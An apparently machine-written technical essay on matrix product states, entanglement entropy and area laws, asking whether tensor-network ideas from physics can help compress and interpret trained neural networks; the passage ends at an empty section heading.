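# Matrix product states and neural network interpretability: does low entanglement show that trained networks can be compressed and read?

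## What is a matrix product state, and why compare it with a neural network?

A matrix product state (MPS) is a way of writing a very large array of numbers as a chain of small arrays. Physicists use it to describe quantum systems of many interacting particles, such as a row of magnetic atoms. It is the basis of the density-matrix renormalization group, which Steven White introduced in 1992 and which became the standard method for one-dimensional systems. Numerical analysts independently developed the same format and call it a tensor train. An MPS saves space only when the parts of the system depend weakly on one another, and the usual measure of that dependence is entanglement entropy.

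Since the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers have also applied the format to neural networks, some to make the networks smaller and others hoping to understand them. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how closely a trained network resembles the quantum states for which the format works.

### A wave function as an array of numbers

The standard example is a row of n spins. Spin is a quantum property of particles such as electrons, and in the simplest case measuring it gives one of two results, up or down. A row of n coins is fully described by n entries of heads or tails, but describing a quantum state of n spins takes many more numbers. Its wave function assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2ⁿ possible arrangements of ups and downs. The squared magnitude of an amplitude is the probability that measuring the whole row gives that arrangement, so the squared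 magnitudes add up to one.

Three spins have 8 amplitudes, and every further spin doubles the number. Fifty spins have 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which would fill some 18 petabytes at the usual 16 bytes per complex number. Storing every amplitude for a piece of ordinary matter, with about 10²³ spins, is impossible. Orús (2013) points out in *A Practical Introduction to Tensor Networks* that the number of arrangements of that many spins far exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. He heads the passage "Hilbert space is far too large", where Hilbert space is the physicists' name for the space of all possible states.

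The amplitudes form a tensor, an array with one index per spin, ψ(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Mathematicians define tensors more abstractly, but Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, treats them in practice as arrays of numbers. A vector is a tensor with one index, a matrix has two, and the wave function of fifty spins has fifty. A tensor with n indices, each taking d possible values, contains dⁿ numbers. The definition isn't specific to quantum mechanics, so a table of an ordinary computer program's output for every combination of fifty yes-or-no inputs is also a tensor, with the same shape as the wave function of fifty spins.

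### Cuts, singular values and entanglement entropy

Linear algebra has better tools for matrices than for tensors with many indices, so the usual first step is to turn the tensor into a matrix by making a cut, which divides the indices into two groups, such as the first k spins and the remaining n − k. Each arrangement of the first group labels a row and each arrangement of the second labels a column, so the tensor's 2ⁿ numbers fill a matrix with 2ᵏ rows and 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ columns.

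The singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes this matrix as a sum:

M = σ₁ u₁v₁† + σ₂ u₂v₂† + …

Each term is a matrix, formed by multiplying a column vector u by a row vector v† and scaling the result by a number σ. The u's are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. The σ's are the singular values, which are never negative, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank of the original matrix. (Orús, like many physicists, instead uses "rank" for the number of indices of a tensor.) Terms with small singular values contribute little. Keeping only the r terms with the largest singular values gives the best rank-r approximation, a result Taylor cites as the Eckart–Young theorem.

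Rank one has a simple meaning for the spins. The amplitude of the whole row is then a number that depends only on the left group times a number that depends only on the right group, and a measurement of one group gives no information about the other. At any higher rank the two groups have some entanglement, and the entropy says how much. To compute it, one squares the singular values, divides by their sum so that they add up to one, and applies Shannon's formula for the uncertainty of a probability distribution:

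pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

S is zero when only one singular value is non-zero. If r singular values are non-zero, S is at most log r, and it reaches this maximum when they are all equal.

Two spins are enough to illustrate this. If all four arrangements have amplitude ½, every entry of the matrix is ½, its rank is one and its entropy is zero. If up-up and down-down each have amplitude 1/√2 and the other two arrangements have none, the rank is two, the singular values are equal and S = log 2. This is about 0.69 with natural logarithms, the highest entropy two spins can have. If up-up instead has a probability of 99% and down-down 1%, the rank is still two, but the entropy falls to about 0.056 because the second term has so little weight. Singular values in arrays produced by training are almost never exactly zero, so we learn very little about those arrays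 from the rank alone.

The recipe needs only an array and a cut, so anyone can use it outside physics. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply it to the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model and call the result "artificial entanglement". They add that a language model is entirely classical and that their entropy is a mathematical quantity that doesn't measure physical entanglement. The same is true of every other use of "entanglement" to describe neural networks.

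### The chain

An MPS replaces the one large tensor by one small tensor per spin. For each site i, and for each value s that the spin there can take, there is a matrix Aᵢ(s). To find the amplitude of an arrangement, one picks the matching matrix at every site and multiplies them in order:

ψ(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = A₁(s₁) A₂(s₂) ⋯ Aₙ(sₙ)

The first matrix has a single row and the last a single column, so the product is a single number. Multiplying two neighbouring matrices means summing over an index they share, called a bond. The number of values this index can take is the bond dimension, usually written χ (chi). Physicists also join small tensors in grids and trees, and all such constructions are called tensor networks. If the large object is a matrix rather than a vector, each site has an input index and an output index, and the chain is called a matrix product operator.

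Each site has d matrices with χ² entries each, so the whole chain has n d χ² numbers. *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks* (Misguich, 2026) gives this count for a chain that closes into a ring. An open chain has somewhat fewer, because the matrices near the ends can be smaller. For 50 spins and a bond dimension of 100, the formula gives 50 × 2 × 100², or one million numbers, and trimming the ends reduces this to about 757,000. They take up about 12 megabytes, compared with 18 petabytes for the full list. The difference in growth matters even more than this saving, because one more spin in the middle adds 20,000 numbers to the chain but doubles the full list.

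Keeping χ small limits how much entanglement a matrix product state can have. A cut between two neighbouring sites crosses one bond, so the matrix for that cut has rank at most χ and entropy at most log χ, which is about 4.6 for χ = 100. Two halves of a row of 50 spins can have an entropy as high as 25 log 2, about 17.3. A matrix product state with χ = 100 cannot represent such a state exactly, or even approximate it closely.

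If χ can be as large as necessary, though, every tensor can be written exactly as a chain, using a series of SVDs. We first cut after the first spin, which gives a matrix with two rows. The column vectors u from its SVD become the first small tensor. The singular values and row vectors form a remainder, a tensor in which a new bond index replaces the first spin. We then group that bond index with the second spin, decompose the remainder in the same way, keep the column vectors as the second small tensor, and continue to the end of the chain. At each step we drop the terms whose singular value is zero, so every bond dimension equals the rank at that cut.

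*Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026) explains that the procedure saves no memory by itself, since the bond dimension can grow exponentially from step to step. Any saving depends on the state being converted. Misguich converts a random state of 14 spins into a chain and gets bond dimensions that double from 2 to 128 in the middle, then halve back to 2. These are the largest values possible at each bond. For a random state of 50 spins, the middle bond would have a dimension of 2²⁵, about 34 million.

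The product state is the other extreme. Each spin has its own pair of amplitudes, and the amplitude of a row of spins is the product of one amplitude from each pair. The two rows of the first matrix are multiples of one another, so its rank is one and the bond index has only one value. The other n − 1 spins are also in a product state, so every later step gives the same result. All the matrices in the chain are therefore single numbers, two per spin, or 100 for 50 spins. The bond dimension is 1 and the entropy is zero at every cut.

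The GHZ state, named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, is half "all up" and half "all down", with amplitude 1/√2 for each of those arrangements and zero for all others. In the first matrix, the row for "up" has its only non-zero entry in the column where all the other spins are up, and the row for "down" has its only non-zero entry in the column where they are all down. The rows are at right angles, so there are two singular values, both 1/√2, and the bond index can record which way the first spin pointed. At the next site there are four combinations of bond index and spin, but the rows for two of them (up followed by down, and down followed by up) contain only zeros, so the rank is again two, as it is along the rest of the chain. In the middle of the chain, the matrix for "up" has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, while the matrix for "down" has its 1 in the bottom right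 corner. The product of an "up" matrix and a "down" matrix is zero, so every arrangement that mixes up and down gets an amplitude of zero. The entropy is log 2 at every cut, however long the chain, and 392 numbers are enough to describe 50 spins.

Misguich gives another example that is more suggestive for interpretability. In the W state, exactly one of n spins is flipped, and it is equally likely to be any of them. The state is a sum of n product states. A chain of bond dimension 2 is enough to represent it, although the obvious way of adding n product states gives bond dimension n. Going from left to right, the bond index has one value until the flipped spin appears and the other value afterwards, and the matrices rule out a second flip. A person can read these matrices as a procedure, consisting of a one-bit memory and the rule for updating it.

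That reading depends on a choice. Between any two neighbouring tensors A and B one may insert an invertible matrix X and its inverse:

A B = (A X)(X⁻¹ B)

The two small tensors have changed, but their product has not. This is the gauge freedom of the chain. For example, let X be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2, on every bond of the GHZ chain. The middle matrix for "up" then has ½ in all four places, and the one for "down" has ½ on the diagonal and −½ off it. The amplitudes are unchanged, but the bond index no longer shows which way the spins point. Gauge freedom also means that n d χ² overstates the number of independent parameters. Of the 757,000 numbers in the 50-spin chain, only about 376,000 are independent.

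A chain also needs an order for its sites, and Misguich warns that the choice of order can make a large difference. For example, 50 spins can form 25 entangled pairs. If partners sit next to each other, no bond dimension exceeds 2. If one partner of every pair sits in the left half of the row and the other in the right half, the middle cut separates all 25 pairs, and the bond dimension there has to be 2²⁵, even though only the labels of the spins have changed. The units in one layer of a neural network usually have no natural order, unlike a row of atoms.

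### The parts of a neural network

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without these non-linear functions, the whole sequence would be equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The vectors passed between layers are called activations, and they differ from input to input.

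Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Together, these vectors are called the residual stream. Each layer reads from them and adds its result to them. For each position, an attention layer computes how much information to take from each position it has access to, then adds the resulting mixture to that position's vector. In this way, the vector for a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up information about the name it refers to. The other main type of layer works on each position separately. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position. Much larger models have the same general layout.

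Someone who has the weights of such a network can run it on any input and inspect every number it computes, and still not know why it gives the answers it does. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through the computations that its parts perform. Taylor describes it as reverse-engineering the algorithms that a network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, expect progress in it to bring greater assurance about how AI systems behave. Much of the work is a search for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, often as directions in the space of activations.

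### The argument in four steps

The W state has far too many amplitudes to list, but writing it as a matrix product state shows that a one-bit memory is enough to generate them. A physicist might therefore be somewhat optimistic that the numbers in a trained network have a similarly simple structure, which the right format could reveal.

Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025) make the comparison most explicitly in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*. Tensorization means rewriting a trained network, or one of its weight matrices, as a tensor network. They note that the wave functions physicists care about have limited correlations, and they expect trained weights and activations to inherit a comparable structure from the data. They suggest that the bond indices, which have no counterpart in an ordinary weight matrix, could give mechanistic interpretability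 something new to study. They concede that training may not produce the structure at all. All three work at Multiverse Computing, which sells compressed AI models, so they know the idea well but also have a commercial stake in it.

The idea is older than their paper. Araz and Spannowsky (2021) trained an MPS to pick out the signals of top quarks in particle collisions and argued that entanglement entropy can help to interpret what such a model has learned. In a review of the area, Valverde and colleagues trace the interest in tensor networks to a formal similarity between quantum entanglement and the statistical correlations in ordinary data.

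Laid out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A generic object of this size is beyond storage.
2. The objects that actually occur are far from generic, and lie in a small, restricted part of the space.
3. Because of the restriction, they have a short description.
4. People can read the short description.

Physicists have good grounds for the first three in many cases. Particles mostly interact locally, and Orús explains that low-energy states under such interactions often obey an area law (a region's entropy grows with its boundary rather than its size), which confines them to a "tiny, exponentially small, corner" of Hilbert space. None of this automatically carries over to neural networks, where each step needs its own evidence.

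Whether a neural network poses an exponential storage problem depends on what we want to store. A weight matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million entries and fits on any laptop. Chen and colleagues treat a matrix of that size as a tensor with 22 two-valued indices, which makes it formally like a wave function of 22 spins, but the matrix was already small enough to store in full. A complete table of what a network does on every possible input grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and fifty yes-or-no inputs already give 2⁵⁰ rows.

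In physics, local interactions give a reason to expect low entanglement, but the claim that trained networks are special has no comparable support. A plausible guess is that trained networks inherit structure from their data. This can be tested by measuring their entropies and comparing them with those of random arrays of the same shape, with some care about the order of the sites.

A short description has to preserve what matters about the original. Compressing an array with an SVD keeps the sum of squared errors over its entries small, which is close to the right goal for a wave function, because its squared amplitudes are probabilities. In a network, a small error in the weights can pass through many non-linear layers before it reaches the output, so the only way to tell whether the compressed network still does its job is to run it.

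Physics helps least with the reading step. Once a physicist has a state as an MPS, energies and correlations are easy to compute, which is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to know how a language model arrives at an answer needs more. The GHZ and W chains are easy to read because they have only two values per bond and someone chose a gauge that makes them clear. A chain with a hundred values per bond, produced by a numerical routine, may be as hard to read as the weights it replaced. Valverde and colleagues are fairly optimistic about tensor networks as interpretable models, but they find no standard way to measure how interpretable one is, and only limited tests on complex, real-world models.

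## When does low entanglement make a wave function compressible?

Almost every wave function is too entangled to fit into a short chain. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, worked out how much entropy to expect from a state picked at random, with every direction in Hilbert space equally likely. For a cut that gives a matrix with m rows and n columns, where both numbers are large and m is no larger than n, the average is

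S ≈ ln m − m/(2n)

The maximum is ln m, so the average falls short of it by at most half a unit. If we cut 50 spins into equal halves, the average is about 16.8 and the maximum 17.3. If we instead separate ten spins from the other 40, the shortfall is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Page also conjectured an exact formula, which *Deviations from maximal entanglement for eigenstates of the Sachdev-Ye-Kitaev model* (2024) lists as since proved. In large systems the entropy concentrates so strongly around its average that, as *Entanglement, randomness and chaos* (2008) puts it, almost all random states behave in essentially the same way.

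Allowing an approximation to such a state hardly helps. Page's calculation also gives the spread of the p's (the squared, normalised singular values), and for an even cut the largest is only about four times the average. A chain with χ = 100 therefore keeps at most 0.0012% of the total weight at the middle of the row.

### Local interactions and an energy gap

Physicists mostly want to compress ground states, the states of lowest energy. The energy comes from the system's Hamiltonian, a matrix that physicists usually write as a sum of terms, each involving a few particles. *Condensed Matter Applications of Entanglement Theory* (2013) points out that the number of parameters in such a sum grows only polynomially with the number of particles. In that sense the Hamiltonian is already a short description of its ground state. This description isn't much use for calculations, because computing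 the amplitudes directly from it means finding an eigenvector of a matrix with 2ⁿ rows.

Entanglement is a better guide to compressibility. Interactions create entanglement, so if only neighbours interact, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings should lie mostly along the boundary. *Quantum Information Meets Quantum Matter* (2015) uses this argument to motivate the area law. Random states obey a volume law instead. A block on a line has at most two ends, however long it is, so an area law keeps its entanglement entropy below a constant.

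Hastings (2007), in *An Area Law for One Dimensional Quantum Systems*, proved this under five conditions:

- The sites form a line, and each has a finite number d of possible values.
- Every term in the Hamiltonian involves only sites within a fixed distance of one another.
- No term is stronger than some fixed limit.
- Only one state has the lowest energy.
- An energy gap separates that state from the next one up.

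The entropy at every cut is then at most

S_max = c₀ ξ′ ln(ξ′) ln(d) · 2^(ξ′ ln d)

where c₀ is a constant of order one and ξ′ is six times a length ξ, which gets longer as the gap gets smaller. The number of sites doesn't appear, so the bound stays put as the chain grows, provided the gap does too. It can be enormous, though. For two-valued spins, and taking c₀ as 1, it is about 130 when ξ is one site and about 6 × 10¹⁴ when ξ is ten. Later proofs did much better.

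Hastings's argument compares the entropy of a block of sites with the entropies of its two halves. The block's entropy is at most the sum of theirs, and equals it only if the halves are independent. If they were independent, one could replace the ground state with a product of two separate pieces without raising the energy, which contradicts the assumption that the ground state is unique and entangled. Because of the gap, if the entropy near some cut is very large, two joined blocks of length l have at least about l/ξ′ less entropy than the sum of their separate entropies. Each further doubling lowers the entropy per site by a similar amount, so after roughly ξ′ ln d doublings it would be negative, which is impossible. The entropy near the cut therefore cannot be that large. The bound contains an exponential because the block length doubles at each step.

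A simpler argument for low entanglement starts from correlations, which die off exponentially with distance in any gapped system of this kind. The argument works on a line if the decay holds for regions of any size, and *Realistic Area-Law Bound on Entanglement from Exponentially Decaying Correlations* (2017) gives such a proof. Weak correlations between small groups of sites are not enough, because in a random state any two spins are almost uncorrelated even though the two halves of the row are almost maximally entangled.

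A neural network least obviously meets the condition about distance, of the five, since every unit in a typical layer connects to every unit in the next. Without that condition, even a gapped chain can have entropy that grows logarithmically with the size of the block, as *Entanglement and Nonlocality in Many-Body Systems* (2015) describes for long-range interactions. For systems in which every particle interacts with every other, *Tunable Ground-State Entanglement in Fully Connected Quantum Systems* (2026) finds ground states whose entanglement ranges from logarithmic growth to a full volume law. With no geometry at all, a gap doesn't guarantee the natural generalisation of the area law. Aharonov and colleagues found a counterexample, which Kim, Kimura, Mackay and colleagues (2025) recount in *Spectral Small-Incremental-Entangling* before proving a modified version of the law that needs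 no locality.

### Which entropy matters

Suppose the entropy is low. How good is a chain with a given bond dimension? Verstraete and Cirac (2006), in *Matrix product states represent ground states faithfully*, answer this through the discarded weight. At the cut after site k, let εₖ(χ) be the sum of all the p's except the χ largest. Then some matrix product state ψ_χ with bond dimension χ satisfies

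‖ψ − ψ_χ‖² ≤ 2 [ε₁(χ) + ε₂(χ) + … + εₙ₋₁(χ)]

The left-hand side is the sum of squared errors over all the amplitudes. We construct ψ_χ by writing the state as an exact chain in a suitable gauge and keeping only the top left χ-by-χ corner of each matrix. The errors from different cuts add rather than multiply. If we discard a millionth of the weight at each of the 49 cuts in a row of 50 spins, the total squared error is below one in ten thousand. *Tree tensor network states represent low-energy states faithfully* (2025) derives similar bounds for tree-shaped networks.

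Verstraete and Cirac also give the example of the XXZ chain, which is a standard model of a row of magnetic atoms and has an exactly known spectrum. When neighbours interact twice as strongly along one axis as along the other two, the largest term at a cut through the middle of an infinite chain has about 93% of the weight by their formula. All the terms after the ten largest together have less than a millionth of the weight.

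The quality of the approximation thus depends on the tail of the distribution, the long list of small p's, and the usual entropy can be low even when the tail is troublesome. Rényi entropies have an adjustable emphasis:

S_α = log(p₁^α + p₂^α + …) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, S_α becomes the ordinary entanglement entropy. Below 1, the small p's count for more, and at α = 0, S_α is the logarithm of the rank. Above 1, the large p's dominate. Verstraete and Cirac prove that if S_α grows no faster than the logarithm of the chain's length for some α below 1, a bond dimension that grows polynomially with that length is enough. *Entropy scaling and simulability by Matrix Product States* (Schuch, Wolf and colleagues, 2007) works out what follows in the other cases.

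| Entropy of a block | Bounded or logarithmic | Grows as a power of the length, below one | Grows in proportion to the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, α below 1 | Efficient chain exists | Undecided | Undecided |
| Ordinary entropy (α = 1) | Undecided | Undecided | No efficient chain |
| Rényi, α above 1 | Undecided | No efficient chain | No efficient chain |

Bounded ordinary entropy does not guarantee that a state is compressible, although an area law for ordinary entropy is what people usually have in mind when they say that low entanglement makes a state compressible. Schuch and colleagues give a counterexample. It starts with 2N sites in a superposition of a product state, with probability 1 − 1/N, and a state made of N maximally entangled pairs, with probability 1/N. The pairs carry N bits of entropy but have a weight of only 1/N, so they contribute about one bit. The full state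 is N² copies of this in a row. A cut passes through one copy at most, and the entropy of any block stays below 4 bits. Leaving out the entangled part of a single copy causes only a small error, but over N² copies these errors accumulate until the approximation has almost no overlap with the true state. The bond dimension therefore has to grow exponentially with N.

Schuch and colleagues designed this state to make the point, and it isn't the ground state of a gapped chain. For those ground states, Hastings showed that the discarded weight falls at least as fast as a power law in χ, so a bond dimension polynomial in the chain length is enough. No such theorem covers trained networks. But when an array is small enough to decompose, as a single weight matrix usually is, its singular values give the discarded weight directly, so there is no need to infer it from an entropy.

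### Finding the chain

Knowing that a good chain exists is some way from having it. White's density matrix renormalization group, or DMRG, is the usual way to find one. White originally described it as a procedure for growing a block of sites while keeping only its most important states. In its modern form it lowers the energy of a matrix product state by adjusting a few numbers at a time:

1. Choose a bond dimension χ and start from any chain, even a random one.
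2. Merge two neighbouring tensors into one and hold all the others fixed. For two-valued spins the merged tensor has 4χ² entries, or 40,000 if χ = 100.
3. Pick a gauge in which the fixed tensors on either side form orthonormal sets of vectors. The energy is then a simple quadratic function of the merged entries, and minimising it is an eigenvalue problem with 40,000 unknowns, where the original problem had 2ⁿ.
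4. Split the merged tensor with an SVD, keep the χ largest singular values and record the discarded weight.
5. Move along by one site and repeat, sweeping to the end of the row and back until the energy stops falling.
6. Increase χ and check that the results settle.

Verstraete and Cirac mention bond dimensions of about 200 as typical in 2006. The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the lowest energy, since each step improves only two tensors and the sweeps can get stuck. Verstraete and Cirac thought this very unlikely in practice. But approximating the ground-state energy of general local Hamiltonians on a line is QMA-hard in the worst case, so even a quantum computer probably can't do it efficiently.

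Landau, Vazirani and Vidick (2013), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for the ground state of 1D gapped local Hamiltonians*, showed that a gap makes it possible to find the ground state in polynomial time. Their algorithm moves along the row from left to right and keeps a list of vectors for the sites it has passed. Some combination of these vectors must form the left part of a good approximation to the ground state. Each new site multiplies the length of the list by d, so the list would soon become unmanageable if the algorithm didn't shorten it. It does this by solving a small optimisation problem for each possible way of joining the left part to the rest. There are only polynomially many of these, because the area law allows a fixed bond dimension at any one cut if the accuracy needed there is also fixed. The algorithm then reduces the bond dimension of the remaining vectors and applies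 an operator that brings the state closer to the ground state, to restore the lost accuracy.

The running time is polynomial in the number of sites, but the exponent grows exponentially as the gap shrinks, so the theorem is more useful for explaining DMRG's success than as a replacement for DMRG. *A polynomial-time algorithm for the ground state of one-dimensional gapped Hamiltonians* (2014) disputes the theorem's scope. It argues that the method covers only chains in which the ground state nearly minimises each term of the Hamiltonian separately, and it gives a deterministic algorithm for all gapped chains.

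### Where the method runs out

At a phase transition the gap closes and Hastings's theorem no longer applies, but the entropy of a block of L sites grows only as the logarithm of L, with a coefficient that depends on the type of transition. In the Ising chain, the simplest quantum model of a magnet, doubling the block adds only about 0.12 to the entropy. Rényi entropies with α < 1 also grow logarithmically, so by Verstraete and Cirac's result a polynomial bond dimension is enough. An area law is therefore not strictly necessary for compression on a line.

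Disturbing a system makes its state far harder to compress. Schuch and colleagues take a row of spins that all point up, a product state with bond dimension 1, and suddenly switch on the Hamiltonian of the critical Ising chain. The entropy of a long block then grows at least in proportion to time, and the bond dimension needed to follow the state grows exponentially. This happens even though the interactions are local, the rule is the same at every site and the whole experiment can be described in one sentence. Locality alone doesn't keep entanglement low; the theorem applies to the state of lowest energy.

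In two dimensions, a chain has to wind back and forth to cover a grid of L by L spins, and a cut through the middle of the grid can have an entropy proportional to L even if the state obeys an area law. The bond dimension must then grow exponentially with L. Physicists avoid this by joining the tensors in a grid, which gives a projected entangled pair state, or PEPS. A straight cut through a PEPS crosses L bonds, so the area law is built in. But computing an amplitude is harder than with a chain, where the multiplication never requires storing more than χ numbers at a time. Working from top to bottom on a grid leaves an open bond in every column, so the intermediate result has χᴸ entries, or about 3.5 billion for a grid 20 spins wide with χ = 3. Exact contraction is #P-hard in general, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, so physicists approximate it in practice.

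Ge and Eisert (2014) proved in *Area laws and efficient descriptions of quantum many-body states* that an area law doesn't even guarantee that a small PEPS exists. Their construction places any state of L spins, however entangled, in one row of the grid and sets every other site to zero. A region's entropy can't exceed the number of entangled spins it contains, which is smaller than the length of its boundary, so the state obeys an area law for every Rényi entropy. A 100 by 100 grid therefore has room for an arbitrary state with 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes. There are far too few descriptions with polynomially many bits to single out every such state, even approximately, so most of them have no small PEPS or any other short description. Ge and Eisert also construct versions that look the same everywhere on the grid, by superposing the possible positions of the row.

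Such states are mostly not ground states of local Hamiltonians, and real ground states are easier to describe. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that, on every two-dimensional grid with local interactions, the ground state obeys an area law if it is unique and there is a gap. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of that release, a companion result for square grids with nearest-neighbour interactions gives a PEPS with an error of at most 1/L and a bond dimension polynomial in L. Together with Ge and Eisert's theorem, this suggests that in two dimensions the short description comes from the local Hamiltonian and the gap, and that low entropy is more a result of these than the reason for the short description.

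The small p's remain difficult even then. On a line, the area law holds for every Rényi entropy with α above zero. But *The Rényi area law conjecture is false below α=1 in high dimensions* (Kuwahara, 2026) constructs gapped systems in two and more dimensions whose ordinary entropy obeys an area law while S_α, for α below 1, grows with the volume. As in Schuch and colleagues' example, the cause is a component of tiny weight that contains very many entangled pairs. These states still have good low-rank approximations across a single cut.

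### What physicists read from the tensors

Once DMRG has produced a chain, physicists can compute energies and correlations from it, and they can also learn a few things from the tensors themselves. Suppose that every site has the same matrices A(s). Probabilities involve each amplitude twice, once as its complex conjugate, so one pairs the chain with its conjugate copy and sums over the spin at each site:

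E = A(1) ⊗ A(1)* + … + A(d) ⊗ A(d)*

This is the transfer matrix, which has χ² rows. (The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other.) A correlation between spins r sites apart contains about r factors of E, so at long distances it shrinks as (λ₂/λ₁)ʳ, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two eigenvalues of largest magnitude. The correlation length is −1/ln|λ₂/λ₁|. A change of gauge alters the entries of E but not its eigenvalues. In the GHZ chain the two largest eigenvalues are equal, so the correlations don't decay with distance, and the first spin always matches the last.

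Affleck, Kennedy, Lieb and Tasaki introduced the AKLT chain in 1987. Its sites are spin-1 particles, which have three possible values, and its exact ground state is a matrix product state with χ = 2. The state's transfer matrix has eigenvalues 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Correlations therefore alternate in sign and fall by a factor of three with each site, so the correlation length is about 0.9 sites.

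The singular values at a cut contain more information than the entropy alone. Li and Haldane proposed in 2008 studying the whole list of values −log pⱼ, which they called the entanglement spectrum. In a long AKLT chain, the spectrum at a cut in the middle consists of two equal values. Pollmann, Turner, Berg and Oshikawa showed in 2010 that every value occurs an even number of times throughout the phase of matter to which the AKLT chain belongs, as long as certain symmetries hold.

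Two gapped systems are in the same phase if one can deform one Hamiltonian continuously into the other without closing the gap, a definition that *Entanglement manipulation and magic area-laws* (2026) also uses. If the path must respect a symmetry, the tensors show which phases are possible. Rotating every spin in a symmetric state leaves the state unchanged, so the rotated tensors must describe the same state as the original ones. They can differ only by a gauge transformation (and a phase factor):

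rotated A(s) = V⁻¹ A(s) V

Every rotation of the physical spins thus has a matrix V that acts on the bond index. For a spin-1 particle, half-turns about two perpendicular axes give the same result in either order. The corresponding V's in a product state are single numbers, so their order doesn't matter either, but in the AKLT chain swapping the two V's changes the sign of their product. A sign can't change gradually from plus to minus, so no path between the two states keeps both the gap and the symmetry. The sign is also why the values in the spectrum come in pairs. In 2011 Chen, Gu and Wen, and separately Schuch, Pérez-García and Cirac, used labels of this type to classify the gapped phases of one-dimensional systems.

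The bond index of the AKLT chain behaves like a particle of spin ½, although every real particle in the chain has spin 1. Experimenters have detected such half-spins at the broken ends of magnetic chains. These materials resemble the ordinary spin-1 chain, for which Haldane predicted a gap in 1983. OpenAI has since proved that the gap exists, and *Extensions of the Haldane gap proof* (2026) extends the argument to higher dimensions and to fermions, which include electrons.

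This is probably the best precedent for the hope that bond indices mean something. Physicists used eigenvalues, degeneracies and signs, which do not change with the choice of gauge, and did not need to interpret individual tensor entries. They knew which symmetry to look for because they had written down the Hamiltonian themselves.

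## Which part of a neural network would correspond to the wave function?

A row of spins has one wave function, in which each spin is a site and the squared amplitudes are probabilities. A neural network has no obvious counterpart to the wave function, and researchers have used at least four different arrays in its place. Each array has its own sites, cuts and norm (the sum of squares one divides by before computing an entropy).

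| Array | Sites | A cut separates | The norm sums over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight matrix | Digits of the row and column numbers | Some digits from the others | All the weights |
| The input-output function | Input variables | Some inputs from the others | All possible inputs |
| The probability distribution over texts | Token positions | Earlier text from later text | All possible texts |
| The activations for one input | Digits of each unit's number | Some digits from the others | All the units |

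### The four candidates

A weight matrix has only two indices, so Chen and colleagues create more by splitting the numbers of rows and columns into prime factors. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this gives 22 sites, one for each of the 11 binary digits of the row number and the 11 of the column number. The first digit of a row number shows whether the row is in the top or bottom half of the matrix, the second narrows this down to a quarter, and so on. They put all the row digits before the column digits. Hamreras, Singh and Orús, in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, instead put the first row digit and the first column digit on one site, the second two on the next, and so on, which makes the chain a matrix product operator (MPO). The same weights can have very different bond dimensions in these two chains.

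The squared norm of a weight matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Rather than a total probability, this sum is the average squared length of the layer's output (before the non-linear function) when the inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Real activations don't meet these conditions.

For the input-output function, the simplest case is the table of outputs for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. Its norm gives every input the same weight, so for an image classifier it consists almost entirely of images that look like static. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, handle continuous inputs by representing each input feature as a short vector x⁽ⁱ⁾. The output is then

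Σ W(d₁, …, d_N) x⁽¹⁾(d₁) ⋯ x⁽ᴺ⁾(d_N)

where the sum runs over all the indices and W has one index per feature. This form is exact for certain networks with polynomial non-linearities, though not for most networks in use. Alexander and colleagues also build a tensor with the same sites from the training data, by averaging the label times the product of the feature vectors over all the examples.

A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens. Each site is then a position in the text, with as many possible values as there are tokens in the vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2). This seems the closest match to physics, but probabilities determine only the squares of the amplitudes. *Qubit seriation* (Acharya, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) uses models called Born machines, in which the probability of an arrangement is the square of the corresponding entry in a matrix product state.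 The array could also hold the probabilities themselves. These choices can give different entropies for the same data. Suppose two bits agree 80% of the time, so that the four arrangements have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. An array of the probabilities has an entropy of about 0.58, and an array of their positive square roots has an entropy of about 0.33. If one of the two larger square roots is made negative, the entropy rises to log 2, the maximum.

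If each unit is treated as a spin, a vector of activations is more like one particular arrangement of the spins than like a wave function, because n units have n activations, while n spins have 2ⁿ amplitudes. Entanglement between units only makes sense for an array that covers combinations of their values, such as their joint distribution over many inputs. One can instead reshape the vector as if it were a weight matrix. GPT-2's 768 activations per position would then give nine sites, because 768 is 2⁸ × 3. Hamreras and colleagues propose keeping activations in this format from one layer to the next, but point out that the usual non-linear functions act on individual entries, so one would have to multiply out the whole chain before applying them.

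### A finding about one array says little about another

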